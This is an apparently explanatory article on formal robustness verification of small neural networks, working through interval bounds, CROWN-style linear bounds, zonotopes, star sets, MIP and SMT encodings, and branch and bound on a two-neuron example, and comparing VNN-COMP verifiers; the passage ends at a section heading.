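# Comparing Formal Robustness Verifiers on Small Neural Networks

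## What a robustness verifier proves

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods, the part of computer science that proves facts about programs mathematically. A verifier is a program that takes a trained network and a statement about it, and tries to prove the statement for every input in a given set, not just the tested ones. Robustness is the property researchers have studied most. An image classifier that labels nearly all its test images correctly can still mislabel an image when someone changes its pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. An altered input that causes such a mistake is called an adversarial example. A robustness verifier tries to prove that no adversarial example exists within a stated distance of an image, or to find one.

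Thirteen verifiers entered the 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition. Which of them to prefer is harder to work out than the number of publications suggests. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, observed that researchers typically test a new method on a few benchmarks, often built for that very method, and against rivals chosen for unclear reasons. Several groups have therefore claimed the state of the art without a direct comparison. Much of the direct comparison that does exist uses small networks, which for present purposes means fully connected or plain convolutional networks with up to about a million parameters. (That is a working limit; the field has no standard one.)

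### The network and the property

A network is a stack of layers, with each layer's output passed to the next as input. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer as a function that multiplies its input vector $x$ by a weight matrix $A$, adds a bias vector $b$ and applies an activation function $f$, so that the output is $f(Ax+b)$. Each neuron produces one entry of the output. The most important activation function in verification is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Everything else in such a network is linear, so the difficulty of verifying it comes from ReLU's change of slope at zero.

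In a fully connected layer, every neuron has a weight for every value in the previous layer. In a convolutional layer, each neuron depends only on a small patch of the image, and all neurons of the same filter share one small set of weights. Both have the form $Ax+b$, but in a convolution most entries of $A$ are zero and the rest are repeated.

A classifier has one output per class, and its prediction is the class with the largest output. Write $f_j(x)$ for the output of class $j$, and let $x$ be an image whose true class is $y$. The network is locally robust at $x$ with perturbation radius $\varepsilon$ if

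$$f_y(x') > f_j(x') \quad \text{for every class } j \neq y \text{ and every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

The max-norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ measures the largest change to any single input value, so the allowed inputs form a box in which each pixel can change by up to $\varepsilon$ independently of the others. For a 28×28 greyscale image, the box has 784 dimensions and $2^{784}$ corners, so even the corners are too numerous to check one by one.

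Researchers do not all use the same definition. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, require only that the network give $x'$ the same label as $x$, even if that label is wrong, whereas Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, require the true label. The two definitions are equivalent when the network classifies $x$ correctly. When it misclassifies $x$, the true-label definition always fails, because $x$ itself violates it. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, prefer to use the network's own output as the reference when training for robustness, because using the true label mixes accuracy into the measure. The choice makes no difference in benchmarks that leave out misclassified images, as image classification benchmarks often do.

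It helps to turn the definition into a single number. Take the smallest lead that the true class has over any rival, anywhere in the box:

$$m(x,\varepsilon) = \min_{j \neq y}\; \min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big( f_y(x') - f_j(x') \big).$$

The network is robust at $x$ exactly when this minimum margin is positive. For example, Bollig gives a network of three ReLU neurons that computes the larger of its two inputs, as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)$. Let this be the output for class 1, and let class 2 have the constant output 0.5. At the input (0.8, 0.3), class 1 has a margin of 0.3. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the first input can drop only to 0.6, so the minimum margin is 0.1 and the network is robust. With $\varepsilon=0.4$, the minimum margin falls to −0.1, and (0.4, 0.3) is a counterexample.

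### What a verifier can return

Verifiers are compared on instances, each consisting of one network, one property and one time limit. A verifier looks for a counterexample to the property, so "sat" (satisfiable) means that a counterexample exists and the property is false (falsified). "Unsat" means that none exists and the property holds (verified). A run can also end in "unknown" (the program stops without deciding), a timeout, or an error such as a crash. None of these three outcomes gives any information about the network.

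Katz and colleagues got most of these results in one set of experiments with their verifier, Reluplex. It proved one property on 41 of 45 networks and timed out on the other four. For another property, it found counterexamples on 35 networks and a proof on one.

A sound verifier never reports a property as proved when it is false. A complete verifier settles every instance it supports, given enough time and memory. Incomplete verifiers are typically sound. They compute a lower bound on the minimum margin and report "verified" if the bound is positive. If the bound is negative, the result is inconclusive. In the toy case with $\varepsilon=0.2$, suppose a program bounds each neuron separately. It finds that the first neuron is at least 0.1, the second at least 0.1 and the third exactly 0, so the output of class 1 is at least 0.2 and the margin is at least −0.3. The true minimum margin is +0.1,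 but the program fails to verify the property because it combines minimums that cannot occur together. The first neuron reaches its minimum only when $x_2=0.5$, and the second only when $x_2=0.1$.

SuperSimple is a deliberately minimal verifier of this incomplete kind. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026), it searches for a counterexample, then computes bounds, and returns "unknown" if the bounds are too loose. A complete verifier would go on to split the problem into cases, but it is guaranteed to reach an answer only with unlimited time and memory. Under a time limit, it also leaves instances undecided, and it can leave more undecided than a fast incomplete verifier does. Soundness can fail in practice too, because rounding errors in computer arithmetic can break a guarantee that holds in exact arithmetic.

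These are all deterministic proofs about a fixed network. The comparison excludes randomized smoothing because it certifies a noise-averaged version of a classifier and allows a small stated probability of error.

### Why a failed attack is not a proof

An attack searches for an adversarial example. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves the input in the direction that most increases the network's error and pulls it back whenever it leaves the box. A successful attack settles the instance, because anyone can check the result by running the network on the input it found. A failed attack doesn't settle whether an adversarial example exists, because the search may have missed one.

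How much a search can miss depends heavily on the method. Casadio and colleagues used random sampling, the weakest kind, on small fully connected classifiers of clothing images and traffic signs. They tested a property closely related to local robustness, that the network's outputs change by no more than a fixed amount, and every sampled point satisfied it. Yet the verifier Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, could establish the property for only 0.5% of the test images on the ordinarily trained clothing network, and for 65.8% on a network trained to satisfy the property. In hundreds of dimensions, the points that violate the property can occupy so little of the box that random samples almost never hit them.

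Good attacks do far better. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) compared a pool of seven attacks with exact calculations of the distance from an image to its nearest counterexample, using small image classifiers. The pool overestimated this distance by only 2.04% to 4.65% on average. That is an excellent estimate of robustness but not a proof, because for any radius between the true distance and the pool's estimate, a counterexample exists that all seven attacks miss.

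The gap may not always be this narrow. SoundnessBench, a benchmark in the 2026 competition, contains networks with planted counterexamples that PGD has trouble finding, to catch verifiers that incorrectly report "unsat". One competition entrant, SobolBox, returns "unsat" based only on sampling and optimization. Its developer describes those answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

### Certified accuracy and its two limits

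Researchers summarize a whole network's robustness with certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust at a given radius. Suppose the network misclassifies one of ten test images. Of the other nine, the verifier proves five robust, finds counterexamples for two and times out on two. Certified accuracy is 50%, but the true share of images that are both correctly classified and robust could be anywhere from 50% to 70%, depending on the two timeouts. Resolving a timeout would either raise the lower bound with a proof or reduce the upper bound with a counterexample, and the bounds would be equal once both timeouts were resolved.

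A second verifier might prove six of the same ten images robust. The network has not changed, so if both verifiers are sound, the ten-point gain in certified accuracy comes from the verifier. This allows verifiers to be compared by their certified accuracy on the same network and images. It also makes a certified accuracy hard to interpret when it is reported without the verifier and time limit.

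The gap can be wide in practice. Ladner and colleagues give figures for two convolutional networks trained to be provably robust on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The radius was 2/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. The verifier was $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, and it had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images.

| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy (lower limit) | Timeouts | Upper limit |
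|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |

Each upper limit is the sum of the two columns before it. The narrower network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher, but the two ranges overlap, so the wider network could be more robust. Finding out would require resolving the timeouts with a better verifier or a longer time limit.

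### Why the test networks are small

Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that the exact problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks: it is among the hardest of the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and nobody knows a method that solves all such problems in polynomial time. Their argument builds a network out of a logic puzzle. In the puzzle, 3-SAT, one has a list of clauses, each containing three true-or-false variables or their negations, and must find values that make every clause true. Write true as 1 and false as 0. A single ReLU neuron then evaluates a clause with entries $q_1,q_2,q_3$:

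$$1-\max\big(0,\;1-(q_1+q_2+q_3)\big).$$

A clause's result is 1 if at least one of its entries is true and 0 otherwise. The negation of $q$ is $1-q$. The sum of all $n$ clause results can reach $n$ only if some assignment satisfies every clause. A few more ReLU neurons force each input to stay close to 0 or 1. Any program that could always decide quickly which outputs such a network can reach would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

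The original proof assumes that a counterexample can be written down compactly, and its treatment of values between 0 and 1 does not quite work. Sälzer and Lange (2022) pointed out and repaired both problems in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. For each ReLU neuron, they guess which side of zero its input falls on, which leaves a linear program that can be solved in polynomial time. The problem is therefore tractable when the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed bound, so the hardness comes from these neurons. It is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

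Strictly, NP-completeness applies to the search for a counterexample. Marro and Lombardi proved it for max-norm local robustness and noted that the opposite task, showing that no counterexample exists, is coNP-complete. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) gives the same coNP-complete classification for proving a property over every input of a ReLU network only four neurons wide.

All of these are worst-case results about networks constructed to be hard to verify. Trained networks are easier, though still hard. A naive program splits on every ReLU neuron, which gives $2^{300}$ cases, or about $2\times10^{90}$, for 300 neurons. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about a tenth of the neurons, the bounds determined whether each of the others was active or inactive.

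Reluplex was tested on ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, in which 45 fully connected networks replaced a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Each network has five inputs, five possible advisories, six hidden layers and 300 ReLU neurons. These networks were large at the time, since earlier dedicated tools had handled a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. The 2017 experiments included an early comparison of tools on eight simple properties, with four hours allowed for each. Reluplex solved all eight and the optimizer Gurobi solved three. Among general-purpose logic solvers, Yices and MathSat solved two each, and Z3 and CVC4 solved none. The experiments also tested local robustness at five input points. For one of these points, the proof took 6 seconds at radius 0.01 and about four hours at radius 0.1.

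Verification benchmarks began to include image classifiers with MNIST, a collection of 28×28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, the early verifiers based on logic solvers and on the simplex method could handle nothing larger than MNIST. König notes that local-robustness benchmarks still most often use a classifier trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10. ACAS Xu also remains in use. The 2026 competition ran its ten original properties as 186 instances, allowing 116 seconds for each, though some had once taken days.

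## How the main kinds of verifier work

Most verifiers search for a counterexample, then bound the network's output, and split the problem into parts if the bound is too loose. They differ mainly in how they compute the bound and in what they split. A network with one input and two ReLU neurons is small enough to work through every method by hand:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+0.5)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5),\qquad -1\le x\le 1.$$

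The output is 0 up to $x=-0.5$, rises to 1 at $x=0.5$ and stays there. The task is to prove that $f$ is below 1.1 for every allowed $x$. This is true, but a network with 784 inputs can't be plotted, so a verifier has to derive an upper bound below 1.1 from the weights. The margin here is $1.1-f$, so an upper bound on $f$ gives a lower bound on the minimum margin. Below, $z_1=x+0.5$ and $z_2=x-0.5$ are the inputs of neurons 1 and 2, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are their outputs.

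### The attack that most tools run first

Most tools look for a counterexample before attempting a proof, because finding one ends the run. In the example, PGD can start from $x=-0.2$, where the slope of $f$ is 1, and climb to $x=0.5$, where $f$ is 1. If it starts from $x=-0.8$, it never moves, because both neurons output zero there and the slope is 0, so attacks usually try several random starting points. No starting point leads to a value above 1, so the attack finds no counterexample, but it shows that the maximum is at least 1.

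Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and a GPU can run many starting points at once, so the attack stays fast even on networks where a proof would take hours. In one set of experiments in *Beta-CROWN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran 200 steps of PGD on each image and started the verifiers only on images where PGD found no counterexample. According to Ladner and colleagues, NNV first simulates a fixed number of inputs, while Agate, an early-stage verifier, runs its attack and its proof search in parallel.

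### Interval bounds

The simplest method bounds each neuron separately, as in the toy case of the previous section. Here, $z_1$ lies in $[-0.5, 1.5]$ and $z_2$ in $[-1.5, 0.5]$. ReLU turns the negative parts into zero, so $y_1$ lies in $[0, 1.5]$ and $y_2$ in $[0, 0.5]$. The largest possible difference is then

$$f \le 1.5 - 0 = 1.5 .$$

This is too loose for the same reason as before: $y_1$ reaches 1.5 only at $x=1$, where $y_2$ is 0.5 and not 0.

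The method takes about as much computation as two forward passes and stores two numbers per neuron, so it can handle high-dimensional inputs and wide layers without serious difficulty. The bound gets looser as the network gets deeper, because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide.

The ranges also show which neurons are unstable, meaning their input can take either sign, as is the case for both neurons in the example. A neuron whose input is never negative passes it through unchanged, and a neuron whose input is never positive always outputs zero. These two kinds are linear over the whole input set and cause no error. The number of unstable neurons, which grows with the perturbation radius, matters more for most of the methods below than the total number of neurons.

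### Linear bounds and the choice of slope

A tighter method replaces each unstable ReLU by two straight lines, one above it and one below it, and keeps everything as a function of $x$. If the neuron's input lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, the lowest valid upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\le \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l).$$

For the lower line, any $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\ge \alpha z$ with a slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is valid.

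To bound $f$ from above, one needs the upper line for neuron 1, which $f$ adds, and the lower line for neuron 2, which $f$ subtracts. With $l=-0.5$ and $u=1.5$, the upper line for neuron 1 is $0.75(x+1)$. The lower line for neuron 2 is $\alpha(x-0.5)$. Together they give

$$f \le 0.75(x+1)-\alpha(x-0.5) = (0.75-\alpha)\,x+0.75+0.5\alpha .$$

The right-hand side is a straight line in $x$, so its maximum over $[-1,1]$ is at one of the ends:

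$$B(\alpha)=|0.75-\alpha|+0.75+0.5\alpha .$$

- With $\alpha=0$, the bound is $0.75+0.75+0=1.5$.
- With $\alpha=1$, the bound is $0.25+0.75+0.5=1.5$.
- With $\alpha=0.75$, the bound is $0+0.75+0.375=1.125$.

Slopes of 0 and 1 do no better than intervals. At 0.75 the $x$ terms cancel, and the bound drops to 1.125.

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which sets the slope to 1 if $u\ge|l|$ and to 0 otherwise. This fixed rule minimizes the area between the line and the ReLU. For neuron 2, $u=0.5$ and $|l|=1.5$, so CROWN uses slope 0 and returns 1.5. The line with slope 0.75 leaves seven times as much area but gives the better bound, because the best slope depends on how the rest of the network uses the neuron, which the area does not reflect.

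α-CROWN, from Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, treats the slopes as adjustable numbers and improves them by gradient steps. In the example, $B(\alpha)$ equals $1.5-0.5\alpha$ for any slope up to 0.75, so the gradient pushes $\alpha$ up from 0 until it reaches 0.75. Every slope along the way is valid, so the program can stop at any moment and still have a sound bound.

In a network with several layers, the same substitution runs backwards. The program writes the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's neurons, replaces each neuron by its upper or lower line according to the sign of its weight, and substitutes the previous layer's formula. It repeats this until only the input is left. The result is a linear function $a^\top x + c$, whose maximum over a box of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x_0$ is

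$$a^\top x_0 + c + \varepsilon\,\|a\|_1 ,$$

where $\|a\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $a$. No optimization solver is needed.

However, the lines require $l$ and $u$ for every hidden neuron, so the program computes these by running the same backward procedure from each layer in turn. Zhang and colleagues give the running time as $O(m^2n^3)$ for $m$ layers of $n$ neurons each, so doubling the depth multiplies it by about four and doubling the width by about eight. They still certified a radius for a network with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one CPU core. The procedure consists of matrix multiplications, so it is well suited to GPUs.

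Optimizing the slopes takes more memory. Wang and colleagues count $O(L^2d^2)$ variables for $L$ layers of width $d$ if every hidden neuron has its own set of slopes for computing its bounds. They considered this too many, so they let the neurons of a layer share one set, which leaves $O(L^2d)$.

An older alternative is to give the problem to a linear-programming (LP) solver. The solver can use both extreme lower lines at once, $y_2\ge 0$ and $y_2\ge x-0.5$. Together with the upper line, they enclose the ReLU in a triangle. The LP then maximizes $0.75(x+1)-\max(0,\,x-0.5)$, which peaks at 1.125 when $x=0.5$. The best slope gives the same number because, as Xu and colleagues explain, the two methods have the same optimum whenever they start from the same bounds on the hidden neurons.

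In deeper networks, optimized slopes can give tighter bounds than the LP, because changing a slope in an early layer also tightens the bounds on later neurons, which the LP treats as fixed. Xu and colleagues found that optimizing the slopes on a GPU was one or two orders of magnitude faster than solving an LP.

### Zonotopes and star sets

Another family of verifiers describes the set of values that each layer can produce, and pushes that set forward through the network. A zonotope is such a set. It writes every neuron as a centre plus multiples of shared symbols that range over $[-1,1]$. In the example, a single symbol $e_1$ stands for $x$. For an unstable ReLU, the standard zonotope method uses two parallel lines and adds a new symbol for the position between them:

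$$y_1=0.5625+0.75e_1+0.1875e_2,\qquad y_2=0.0625+0.25e_1+0.1875e_3 .$$

Subtracting gives $f=0.5+0.5e_1+0.1875e_2-0.1875e_3$, with a maximum of $0.5+0.5+0.375=1.375$. This beats the interval bound because the two $e_1$ terms partly cancel.

The formula for linear bounds gives the same number with $\alpha=0.25$, the slope of neuron 2's upper line. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows that this holds generally. The zonotope verifier DeepZ, the linear-bound method Fast-Lin and the verifier Neurify all amount to linear bounds whose lower line has the same slope as the upper one. Letting the lower slope differ usually tightens the bounds, although CROWN's rule gives a looser bound than the zonotope in this example. Zhang and colleagues found that CROWN certified radii 21% larger than Fast-Lin's on an MNIST network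 with four layers of 1,024 neurons, and 26% larger on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, but took roughly twice as long.

A zonotope verifier needs only one forward pass, but its memory use grows during that pass. The zonotope starts with one symbol per perturbed input, so 784 for an MNIST image, and gains one for each unstable neuron. Each later layer multiplies its weights by a matrix with one column per symbol. GPUs handle this well until the matrix no longer fits in memory.

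A star set is more flexible. It also writes the neurons as a centre plus multiples of some variables, but those variables can satisfy arbitrary linear constraints instead of only lying in $[-1,1]$. This allows two modes. In the approximate mode, the verifier encloses each unstable ReLU in its triangle and solves an LP, which gives 1.125 again. In the exact mode, it cuts the set in two wherever a neuron changes sign:

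| Range of $x$ | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | $f(x)$ | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-1$ to $-0.5$ | inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 |
| $-0.5$ to $0.5$ | active | inactive | $x+0.5$ | 1 |
| $0.5$ to $1$ | active | active | 1 | 1 |

The exact maximum is 1, which proves the property. Two neurons have four combinations of states, but the fourth, with neuron 1 inactive and neuron 2 active, would need an $x$ both below $-0.5$ and at least 0.5. An LP solver detects that this set is empty and discards it. In the worst case, the number of sets doubles at every unstable neuron, and each set needs its own LPs. The sets are independent, so star-set tools can divide them among CPU cores.

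### Mixed-integer and SMT encodings

The exact problem can also go to a general-purpose solver. A mixed-integer program (MIP) is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. It describes an unstable ReLU exactly with one extra variable $\delta$, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive:

$$y\ge 0,\quad y\ge z,\quad y\le u\,\delta,\quad y\le z-l\,(1-\delta),\quad \delta\in\{0,1\}.$$

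These constraints force $y=z$ when $\delta=1$ and $y=0$ when $\delta=0$. A MIP solver first lets $\delta$ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the constraints back into the triangle. In the example, it finds a maximum of 1.125 at $x=0.5$, with $\delta_1=0.75$. Since $\delta_1$ is not a whole number, the solver then tries both 0 and 1. The maximum is 0 with $\delta_1=0$ and 1 with $\delta_1=1$, so the property holds.

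Solving time depends mainly on the number of $\delta$ variables, one per unstable neuron. Tighter bounds $l$ and $u$ reduce solving time by leaving fewer neurons unstable and making the triangles of the remaining unstable neurons thinner. MIP solvers such as Gurobi run on CPUs, and their running time varies greatly with how the network was trained. Salman and colleagues gave a MIP solver up to an hour per problem on fully connected MNIST networks with only two hidden layers of 100 neurons. It finished on the networks trained to have tight LP bounds, but hit the limit on ordinarily and adversarially trained ones.

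Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine logical case analysis with arithmetic. They look for values that satisfy both the network's constraints and the negation of the property, here $f\ge 1.1$. Reluplex and Marabou first satisfy only the linear constraints, using the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs. In the example, that might produce $x=0$, $z_1=0.5$, $y_1=1.1$ and $y_2=0$. This breaks the rule for neuron 1, whose output should be 0.5, so the solver adjusts the values and tries again. It splits a neuron into its two cases only if these repairs keep failing. König notes that Marabou also deduces facts about neurons that allow it to simplify them. As with MIP, the running time depends mostly on how many neurons need splitting, and the simplex core runs on a CPU.

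NeuralSAT uses conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from logic solvers. When a combination of neuron states cannot contain a counterexample, the solver adds a logical rule that excludes it. For example, if NeuralSAT first assumes that neuron 1 is active, the maximum of $f$ is 1, which contradicts $f\ge 1.1$, so it adds the rule that neuron 1 must be inactive. The maximum is then 0, which also contradicts $f\ge 1.1$, so the answer is "unsat". The rule saves little work with two neurons, but in a network with hundreds, a conflict among the states of three neurons rules out every later case that contains the same combination.

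### Branch and bound

MIP solvers use branch and bound, and most recent verifiers build their own version around a fast bounding method. The algorithm keeps a list of undecided cases. It repeatedly picks one, splits it in two on a neuron or an input, bounds both halves, and deletes any half whose bound proves the property. It stops when the list is empty or it finds a counterexample.

**Splitting neurons.** Split neuron 1 in the example. If it is active, $y_1=x+0.5$ exactly, and

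$$f\le x+0.5-\alpha(x-0.5).$$

With $\alpha=1$ the $x$ terms cancel and the bound is 1. If neuron 1 is inactive, $y_1=0$, and $\alpha=0$ gives $f\le 0$. The larger of the two bounds is 1, which is the true maximum and is below 1.1. With CROWN's slope of 0, the active case would instead have a bound of 1.5 and need another split.

Which neuron the verifier splits also matters. Splitting neuron 2 gives 1.125 in both halves if the program keeps neuron 1's old range, so the split achieves nothing. Verifiers therefore rank the candidates. A common rule, BaBSR, estimates how much each split would improve the bound and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. Filtered Smart Branching (FSB) takes the best few candidates from BaBSR, computes actual bounds for them and picks the best. On a small CIFAR-10 network, replacing BaBSR with FSB reduced the average number of branches in Wang and colleagues'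 verifier from about 510,000 to 208,000, and the average time from 226 to 118 seconds.

Fast bounding methods can fail to detect an impossible case that an LP solver would rule out. Suppose the program has split both neurons and reaches the impossible case from the star-set example, with neuron 1 inactive and neuron 2 active. It sets $y_1=0$ and $y_2=x-0.5$, so $f=0.5-x$. It then maximizes $f$ over all of $[-1,1]$ and gets 1.5 at $x=-1$, although neuron 2 is not active there. No neurons are left to split, so the case remains undecided. Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound with linear bounds alone is incomplete for this reason. Their verifier uses an LP solver in such cases.

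β-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, solves the problem inside the bound itself. The split tells us that $x-0.5\ge 0$ and $x+0.5<0$. Multiplying these by non-negative numbers $\beta_2$ and $\beta_1$ gives terms that can only raise the right-hand side:

$$f\le 0.5-x+\beta_2(x-0.5)-\beta_1(x+0.5).$$

Choosing $\beta_2=1+\beta_1$ removes $x$ and leaves $f\le-\beta_1$. Setting $\beta_1=0$ already gives a bound of 0, which closes the case. As $\beta_1$ grows, the bound falls without limit, which proves that the case contains no inputs. The program optimizes the $\beta$ values and the slopes together by gradient steps. Wang and colleagues proved that the resulting verifier is complete without an LP solver.

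This makes it practical to process very many cases. On the same CIFAR-10 network, an LP-based verifier that also used BaBSR averaged about 1,000 branches in 2,368 seconds, or more than two seconds per branch. β-CROWN took less than half a millisecond per branch. Part of the gap is due to hardware, because the LP-based figures come from earlier work, but most of the gain comes from β-CROWN bounding hundreds of cases in one batch on a GPU. GPU memory limits the batch size, and the total number of cases can still double with every unstable neuron.

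**Splitting inputs.** A verifier can instead split the input box. If $[-1,1]$ is cut at 0, plain CROWN gives a bound of 0.5 on the left half, where neuron 2 is inactive. On the right half, neuron 1 is active, CROWN's rule now picks slope 1 for neuron 2, and the bound is 1. This single cut proves the property. Interval bounds can also prove it, but repeated halving needs ten pieces. Eight of them lie between 0.5 and 1, because there the bound exceeds the true value by the width of the piece.

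Input splitting works well when a network has few inputs, as in ACAS Xu, which has five. The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and cutting the range of each pixel in an MNIST image once would produce $2^{784}$ of them. Verifiers of image classifiers therefore mostly split neurons.

A verifier can also shrink a box without splitting it. The zonotope in the example allows $f$ to reach 1.1 only where $0.875+0.5x\ge 1.1$, that is, where $x\ge 0.45$, so the rest of the range needs no further work. Recomputing the zonotope on $[0.45,1]$, where neuron 1 is active, gives a bound of about 1.05 and proves the property. CORA uses a refinement of this kind, which repeatedly encloses the inputs that might still be unsafe. α,β-CROWN gained a related technique, Clip-and-Verify, in 2025. Its developers report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition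 (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) that the technique cut problem size and running time by more than half on one set of control problems.

### The limit on bounding neurons one at a time

In the example, no choice of slope gives an upper bound lower than 1.125, and neither does an LP. The triangle is already the smallest convex shape that contains the ReLU's graph between $l$ and $u$, and $l$ and $u$ are exact, so a method that encloses each neuron separately in this way cannot prove $f<1.1$ without splitting, however long it runs.

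Salman and colleagues showed that this limit applies to every verifier that replaces each activation function with a convex enclosure based on that neuron's own input range. These verifiers include interval bounds, zonotopes, CROWN and LPs with triangles. They also proved that, for ReLU and most other common activation functions, the dual of the original problem has the same limit as the best of these enclosures. The dual is a reformulation in which every feasible point gives a valid bound, and some researchers had hoped to do better by using it.

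They then measured how much this matters in practice. They computed the best possible LP bound by solving separate LPs for every hidden neuron. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 machines and took more than 22 CPU-years. The table shows results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies or that have a counterexample within the radius. The table gives a lower limit on this share from an attack and an upper limit from proofs.

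| Training and radius | Lower limit (PGD) | Range left by the MIP solver | Upper limit, best LP | Upper limit, fast linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial examples, 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| LP-based bounds, 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% (exact) | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the adversarially trained network, that computation lowered the upper limit from 71% to 62%. The MIP solver proved that the true figure is at most 34%, so at least 27 percentage points of the LP's result come from the relaxation. The size of this error depends on the network. It is small for the network trained with LP-based bounds, because training pushed its weights towards values for which such bounds are tight.

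Branching gets past the limit because each split removes a triangle. The other way is to tighten the enclosure, which multi-neuron methods do by deriving joint constraints for small groups of neurons. In the example, the inequality $y_1-y_2\le 1$ holds for every $x$, and an LP that includes it returns 1 immediately. Here the inequality happens to be the answer itself, but in a real network it would be one of many relations between hidden neurons. Wang and colleagues give results for a fully connected MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons. Plain linear bounds proved 16.0% of the images robust in 0.7 seconds per image, while PRIMA, a multi-neuron method, proved 51.0% in 159 seconds per image. Their own verifier, which combined branching with MIP-computed bounds on some hidden neurons, proved 69.9% in 102 seconds per image. The attack results showed that at most 84.2% of the images could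 be robust.

A convex enclosure can also become tighter without linking neurons. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) considers a neuron together with all the inputs that feed into it, instead of only the range of their weighted sum. The resulting inequalities are stronger than the triangle, and the paper's fast propagation algorithm gives tighter bounds on standard test networks than any triangle-based method can. The gain depends on the neuron having several inputs, so this approach would still return 1.125 in the one-input example. Semidefinite programming, a more general kind of convex optimization, also captures interactions within a layer, but it is very slow. Wang and colleagues cite two to three GPU-hours per property for one such verifier, or 5,400 GPU-hours for 200 images.

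Cutting planes add joint constraints to branch and bound. A cutting plane is an inequality that every whole-number solution of the MIP satisfies but some fractional solutions violate, such as the one with $\delta_1=0.75$ above. MIP solvers routinely generate them. GCP-CROWN, from *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022), takes cuts from a MIP solver and adds them to GPU bound propagation through extra multipliers, much as β-CROWN does with splits. A good cut tightens many cases at once. The solver is generic and doesn't use the network's structure, so stronger or faster cuts may exist.

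### Where the tools fit

The table classifies the verifiers that recur in comparisons. The entries for α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT, CORA, NNV and nnenum follow their developers' descriptions in the 2025 and 2026 competition reports. The other entries follow König, who tested those tools as complete verifiers.

| Verifier | How it bounds | What it splits | Main hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds with optimized slopes, split multipliers and cuts; MIP on smaller networks | Neurons or inputs | GPU |
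| MN-BaB | Linear bounds with multi-neuron constraints; sometimes a full MIP | Neurons or inputs | GPU |
| BaDNB | A dual formulation of the MIP | Neurons, chosen by FSB | GPU |
| NeuralSAT | Bounds inside an SMT-style search | Neurons, with clause learning | GPU |
| PyRAT | Several kinds of zonotope | Inputs on smaller networks, neurons on larger ones | CPU or GPU |
| CORA | Zonotopes in batches | Inputs and neurons together | GPU |
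| NNV | Star sets | Neurons, in exact mode | CPU |
| nnenum | Star sets, with cheaper approximations first | Neurons | CPU |
| Marabou | Simplex and deduced bounds | Neurons, as late as possible | CPU |
| VeriNet | Symbolic intervals | Neurons, by influence on the output | CPU |
| Neurify | Symbolic intervals | Neurons, chosen with gradient information | CPU |

"Symbolic intervals" is another name for linear bounds. A verifier that uses them passes formulas in terms of the inputs through the network instead of plain numbers. VeriNet combines symbolic intervals with a gradient-based search for counterexamples.

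These families now overlap. nnenum has preliminary support for CROWN-style linear bounds alongside its star sets. NNV starts with a loose star-set approximation, moves to a tighter one and uses the exact method last. It also has a GPU method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Vibecheck, a newcomer in 2026, combines zonotopes, star sets, MIP solving, optimized slopes and GPU branch and bound. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

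Many of the tools also switch methods between benchmarks. α,β-CROWN uses its MIP formulation only on smaller networks, and PyRAT chooses its splitting strategy based on the size of the problem. Either tool's results on small and large networks may therefore come from different algorithms.

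## Choosing the verifiers and giving them equal conditions

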